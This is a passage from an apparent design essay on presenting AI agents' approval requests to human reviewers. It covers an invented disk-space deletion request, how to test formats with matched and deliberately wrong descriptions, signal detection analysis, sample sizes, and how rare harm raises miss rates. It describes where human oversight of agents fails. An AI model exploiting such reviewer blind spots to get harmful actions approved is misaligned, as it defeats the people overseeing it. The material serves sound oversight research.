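Many reviewers skim, so an approval request shouldn't open with raw evidence. A reasonable compromise is to start with the user's instruction and a short summary of the action's consequences, which the harness builds from checked facts. The agent's assumptions and any unchecked points come next, followed by the exact command. The agent's argument for the action stays collapsed until the reviewer opens it.

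### Six kinds of action

In the table below, "tested" means a study measured how well people did with that information, or how often they made that error. It doesn't mean the layout works. Some entries come from studies of people reviewing code or finished work, and are marked as such. "Inference" means the entry follows from other evidence and nobody has measured it directly.

| Action | Show first | Keep one step away | Error that remains likely |
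|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | The combined effect, the real targets and the command (inference) | The full list of paths and the dry-run output (inference) | Approving a harmless-looking command that calls a harmful script (tested, in a game) |
| File edit | The diff, starting with shared code, data and permissions, plus callers that delete, send or pay (inference) | Generated files and full test results (inference) | Missing a mistake that shows only when two parts of the code are compared (tested on code review) |
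| Email | The instruction, the recipients and what any attachment was made from (tested) | The records of the steps that produced the attachment (tested) | Missing forbidden data that has passed through several files (tested) |
| Payment | The total, the payee, what it buys and whether it repeats (inference) | The order page and the terms for refunds (inference) | Approving the right purchase on the wrong terms (inference) |
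| Database change | The number of rows affected, with examples of the most serious changes (inference) | The query and the complete list of rows (inference) | Missing a rare kind of row that the examples leave out (inference) |
| Click in a graphical interface | What the button will do, with the button marked on a current screenshot (inference) | The earlier pages, with their filters and settings (tested on finished work) | Accepting a wrong choice because the steps before it look sensible (tested on finished work) |

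The tested entries for email come from the ledger study, where people saw all of this information together.

Clicks need extra care because people may not notice when something has gone wrong. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 14 of 31 users had at least one operational error, and many of those using OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a browser, didn't notice the errors at all. If the current page shows an error message, the request should include a written note about it.

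### The finished disk-space request

The request below combines these choices. Each letter in square brackets is a link that opens evidence in the same window. The whole example is invented, including the file names and dates.

```
APPROVAL REQUEST                          The agent is waiting for you

You asked:      "Free up disk space by deleting old build output."

This would:     Permanently delete 3 folders under vendor/ (150 MB) that
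                the build does not recreate [A] and that are not stored
                in Git [B].
                Also delete 11 folders (1.95 GB) that the build
                recreates [A].

Latest changes  vendor/maps/dist/regions.json      6 days ago
in vendor/:     vendor/charts/dist/colours.css     3 weeks ago
                vendor/editor/dist/toolbar.js      2 months ago

Agent assumed:  Every folder named "dist" is old build output.

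Not checked:    Backups outside this computer
                Whether the shop uses the files under vendor/

Command:        find . -type d -name dist -prune -exec rm -rf {} +
Runs in:        /home/ana/shop

   ( Delete only the 11 folders )    ( Delete all 14 folders ... )
   ( Don't run this command )        ( Don't delete any dist folders )

Open:  [A] Test build    [B] Git check    [C] All 14 paths
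       [D] Agent's reasons
```

If the reviewer opens the test build, the panel starts with the folders that the build failed to produce:

```
[A] Test build
    Not recreated:            vendor/maps/dist      85 MB
                              vendor/charts/dist    40 MB
                              vendor/editor/dist    25 MB
    Recreated and identical:  11 folders            [show]
    Copied before the build:  Files in Git, no dist folders
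    Full build log            [show]
```

A reviewer who reads only the first few lines still sees the reason to refuse. The dates may remind the user of the hand edits. The assumption has no tick or cross beside it, and the user can compare it with the facts above.

The first button offers the narrower deletion. Clicking "Delete all 14 folders" leads to a second question. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that irreversible actions could require additional confirmation like this.

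The user can refuse either one command or a whole approach, a distinction *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends. If the user chooses "Don't run this command", the agent can still propose something narrower. "Don't delete any dist folders" also rules out other ways of deleting them, and the harness has to enforce that. If the user does nothing, the agent keeps waiting.

Nobody has tested this screen, and four buttons may be too many for some users. It is also far too long for routine requests.

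## Testing a format before relying on it

The finished disk-space request might not help people spot harm any better, even though its layout looks sensible. A designer can test this by showing people the same actions in two formats and comparing their decisions.

### Matched requests

Each harmful action in the test needs a harmless counterpart that looks as similar as possible. For the disk-space command, the counterpart is the same command in a project where the build recreates all 14 folders. If a format leads people to refuse both, they are probably reacting to `rm -rf`. If they approve both, the format isn't conveying the facts about `vendor/`. Each person should see only one of the two, because the difference between them would reveal what the test is about.

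The designer should write down in advance which actions people ought to refuse, and why. It helps if two colleagues who know the user's instruction each list these actions independently. If they disagree about an action, as people might about `cat ~/.zshrc` in the browser game, that action doesn't belong in the test.

The test should also cover several kinds of harm, because a format may help people spot only some of them. Examples include a deletion that is visible in the command, a harmful script with a harmless name, and a series of actions that together amount to a violation.

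People should be assigned to formats at random. If the test is of a new arrangement, both formats must contain the same facts, which is why Hossain and colleagues kept the monitor's verdict off the ledger's screen. If the test is of whether a particular fact helps, the formats should differ only in whether they include it.

### Deliberately wrong descriptions

A test with only accurate descriptions, such as the ledger study, shows how a format performs on a good day, so the designer should add a few wrong ones. For the disk-space command, there are four versions:

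| | Accurate description | Wrong description |
|---|---|---|
| Project with hand-edited files | "The build does not recreate 3 of the 14 folders" | "The build recreates all 14 folders" |
| Project with only build output | "The build recreates all 14 folders" | "The build does not recreate 3 of the 14 folders" |

The evidence that contradicts the wrong description has to be on the screen or one click away, or nobody could catch the mistake. Most descriptions should be accurate, because people who catch several false ones will start to distrust them all.

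The results show how accurate the descriptions need to be. If *e* is the share of harmful actions that get a wrong description, then

unsafe approval rate = (1 − *e*) × *U*(accurate) + *e* × *U*(wrong)

where the two *U*s are the unsafe approval rates with accurate and wrong descriptions. With the ledger's accurate statements, the rate was 24.2%. Suppose it rises to 80% when the statement is wrong, which is an invented figure. The ledger would then lose its advantage over the log's 32.5% once about 15% of the statements about harmful actions were wrong.

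Reviewers may well miss most wrong descriptions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as false statements.

### What to record besides the decision

Comprehension questions should come after the decision, since a question such as "Does this delete anything under `vendor/`?" would show people where to look. A good first question is an open one, such as "What will be different once this has run?" People who reject the action should also say why, since they can make the right decision without having found the problem.

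The test should record how long each decision takes and how confident people are in it, from 0 to 100%, but neither measure shows whether they noticed the fact that mattered.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 people who used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

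One task was to add up a customer's charges and refunds, and the defective code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

People resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got in each one:

| What people did | Tasks, out of 71 |
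|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from it | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They resolved the other two defects in different ways, such as by reading and editing the code directly.

People did some extra checking in 92% of the tasks but had evidence that could expose the defect in only about half. Their confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had resolved the defect. They left it in place in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share of defects they resolved varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, while average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish success from failure either.

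People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on the others. They presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair, so the difference doesn't show that slower reviewers are better.

These were short exercises with planted defects, and people were judging finished code instead of approving an action, but the tracing method carries over well. In the disk-space request, the designer can log whether people opened the panel that lists the folders the build failed to recreate. If few did, the list needs to be more prominent. If many read it and approved anyway, they may not have understood what the list meant, and moving it won't help.

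Participants should also not learn their results until the end. Dissanayake and colleagues showed people their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Practice may explain some of the rise, but one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

### Discrimination and criterion

Approval rates for unsafe and legitimate actions often fall together, which makes it hard to tell which format is better. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, measures separately how well people distinguish harmful actions from acceptable ones and how readily they refuse. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as a signal detection task.

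The theory assumes that each request gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of harm, and that the reviewer refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. Harmful requests give more evidence on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, *d*′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of the groups' spread. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages.

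Let *H* be the share of harmful actions that people refuse (hits), and *F* the share of acceptable actions that they refuse (false alarms). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. A *d*′ of 0 means people refuse harmful and acceptable actions equally often. A positive *c* means they lean towards approval.

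With the short description in the ledger study, people refused 54 of 120 violating actions and 10 of 120 acceptable ones. That gives *z*(0.450) = −0.126 and *z*(0.083) = −1.383, so *d*′ = 1.26 and *c* = 0.75. The same sums for all four interfaces give:

| | Description | Arguments | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating actions refused | 45.0% | 56.7% | 67.5% | 75.8% |
| Acceptable actions refused | 8.3% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
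| Discrimination, *d*′ | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

People with the fuller interfaces distinguished unsafe actions from acceptable ones better and also refused more readily. Both changes reduced unsafe approvals. Greater readiness to refuse alone (a criterion of 0.19 instead of 0.75) would have cut unsafe approvals from 55% to 33%, but people would have refused 21% of the acceptable actions. Better discrimination alone would have cut unsafe approvals to 45%, with 5% of the acceptable actions refused.

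*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets in which people received an AI's advice on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions. When the advice contradicted their own judgement, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. If rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit and rejecting right advice as a false alarm, *d*′ is only about 0.43.

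A format can also shift people's criterion without changing their accuracy much. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor *d*′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who got a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present (their *c* was 0.19 to 0.34 lower), which accuracy alone would not have shown. People who knew more about such puzzles had a higher *d*′, but their criterion was no different.

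### What pooled counts hide

The figures for the ledger study come from pooled counts, which treat 120 decisions by 20 people as if 120 people had made one each. Somebody who is wary of every attachment will refuse several requests for the same reason, so the decisions contain less information than 120 independent ones would. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for this in their analysis of approval rates, but the *d*′ values above include no such adjustment.

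Even if every decision were independent, the difference in *d*′ between the description and the ledger would have a standard error of about 0.28. The observed gain is 0.52, which chance could just about explain. The criterion changed by 0.57, with a standard error of about 0.14, so that change is much less likely to be due to chance. The gain in *d*′ from the log to the ledger is only 0.17, which is less than its standard error of about 0.27.

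Pooling can also distort *d*′. Suppose two reviewers each have a *d*′ of 2, but one leans heavily towards approval (*c* = 1) and the other towards refusal (*c* = −1). Together they refuse 74% of harmful actions and 26% of acceptable ones, which gives a pooled *d*′ of only 1.28.

It is therefore better to calculate *d*′ for each person, or to fit a statistical model that includes differences between people. With only six harmful actions each, some people will refuse all six, which gives a hit rate of 1, and *z*(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, so six out of six becomes 6.5 out of 7, or 93%. With so few trials, this correction changes the result a lot, which is a reason to give each person more trials.

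### How many people a test needs

The number of decisions needed to compare two unsafe approval rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

for each format. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For the log's 32.5% and the ledger's 24.2%, *n* is about 460 independent decisions on violating actions.

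If each person makes *m* such decisions, and *r* is the correlation between decisions by the same person, the designer has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With six decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5, which raises the requirement to 690 decisions, or about 115 people per format, compared with 20 in the ledger study.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. If it were 0.3, the test would need about 190 people per format instead of 115. With a correlation of 0.1, doubling the number of violating actions from 6 to 12 per person would still leave the test needing about 80 people per format.

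Showing that a format does not reduce legitimate approvals takes even more people. Hossain and colleagues say they can't claim that the ledger keeps the legitimate approval rate within five points of the log's. If the true rate were 87% for both formats, confirming that they differ by less than five points would take about 710 independent decisions per format, or nearly 180 people under the same assumptions.

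Few product teams can recruit that many. With 20 people per format, a test could reliably detect only a large improvement, such as a fall in unsafe approvals from 32.5% to about 14%. Small tests can still reveal faults. If four of the first five people think that `-prune` protects the `dist` folders, the designer can rewrite the request without waiting for a statistically significant result.

### What the rates mean for 1,000 requests

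To see what the ledger study's rates would mean in ordinary use, suppose that 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful:

| | Description | Arguments | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions approved, out of 5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Good actions refused, out of 995 | 83 | 100 | 124 | 141 |
| Hours of review | 4.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 9.2 |

Compared with the conventional short description, the ledger would prevent about 1.5 harmful approvals, but people would also refuse about 58 more good actions and spend about 4.7 more hours on review. The hours are based on median times, so a few very slow decisions could make the real total higher.

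Preventing each harmful approval would therefore take three hours of reading and lead to about 38 needless refusals. If a needless refusal wastes two minutes, the total is a little over four hours. That time is well spent if it prevents the deletion of a customer database, but not if it only prevents a misfiled document. A harness could use the full ledger for actions that might do serious damage and a shorter request for the rest.

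### When harm is rare

These sums assume that people would behave the same way with 5 harmful requests in 1,000 as they did with 6 in 12, but they probably wouldn't. In visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people miss far more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with simulated luggage in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

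*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one. Their criterion shifted by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, though shifts tended to be larger in small studies, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. People's ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't change significantly.

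If the same thing happened with the ledger, *d*′ might stay at 1.77 while the criterion rose from 0.19 to, say, 1.0. People would then approve about 55% of unsafe actions, the same as with the short description in the experiment, and refuse only 3% of good actions instead of 14%. The ledger could still be better than a short description, since people's criterion would presumably rise with the short description too, but a designer couldn't rely on the unsafe approval rate staying at 24.2%.

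Approval requests may not follow the same pattern. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, but someone reviewing an agent's actions seldom finds out so quickly. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people became more willing to report a category as it grew rarer.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1% of those images. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because a vote amplifies whatever error most people make.

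A realistic test should therefore include a condition in which harm is rare, but this takes a lot of participants' time. If one request in 50 is harmful and each request takes 33 seconds, a participant spends almost half an hour to produce one decision about a harmful request. At one such decision per participant, the 460 decisions would take 460 people per format.

Alternatively, developers could measure reviewers' performance on the job by occasionally inserting a harmful request that the harness will never carry out. Airport security already uses a similar system, described in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). It adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags, tells screeners when they have spotted one, and tracks each screener's performance.

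Planted items can also make people better at finding real ones. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers mixed in displays with known targets and showed them the answer after each one. In later experiments, the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Planting only `rm -rf /` commands would therefore do little to help people notice a suspicious attachment. Users should know that the product plants requests. Planting too many would waste their time and teach them to treat a real danger as another test.

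*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends a similar test for AI companies, where AI monitors check what agents do and pass suspicious cases to staff. The test would measure how reliably those staff catch problems, including ones the monitors miss. The paper reports that nobody has yet run or published a comparable test.

### Signs that a format fails

Some results should stop a designer from releasing a format, even if users say they like it:

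- Approval rises or falls for harmful and acceptable actions alike, and *d*′ doesn't improve.
- Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't, as in the small study of summaries of an agent's work. It is worst when people become surer of the harmful actions they approve.
- Wrong descriptions go unnoticed. If people approve more harmful actions with a wrong description than with no description at all, the format is safe only when the program that writes the descriptions almost never makes a mistake.
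- People refuse the right actions but can't say what was wrong with them. They may be reacting to a red label or an alarming command, and will miss harm that looks routine.
- People open the evidence but not the part that could change their answer, such as the list of folders that the build didn't recreate.
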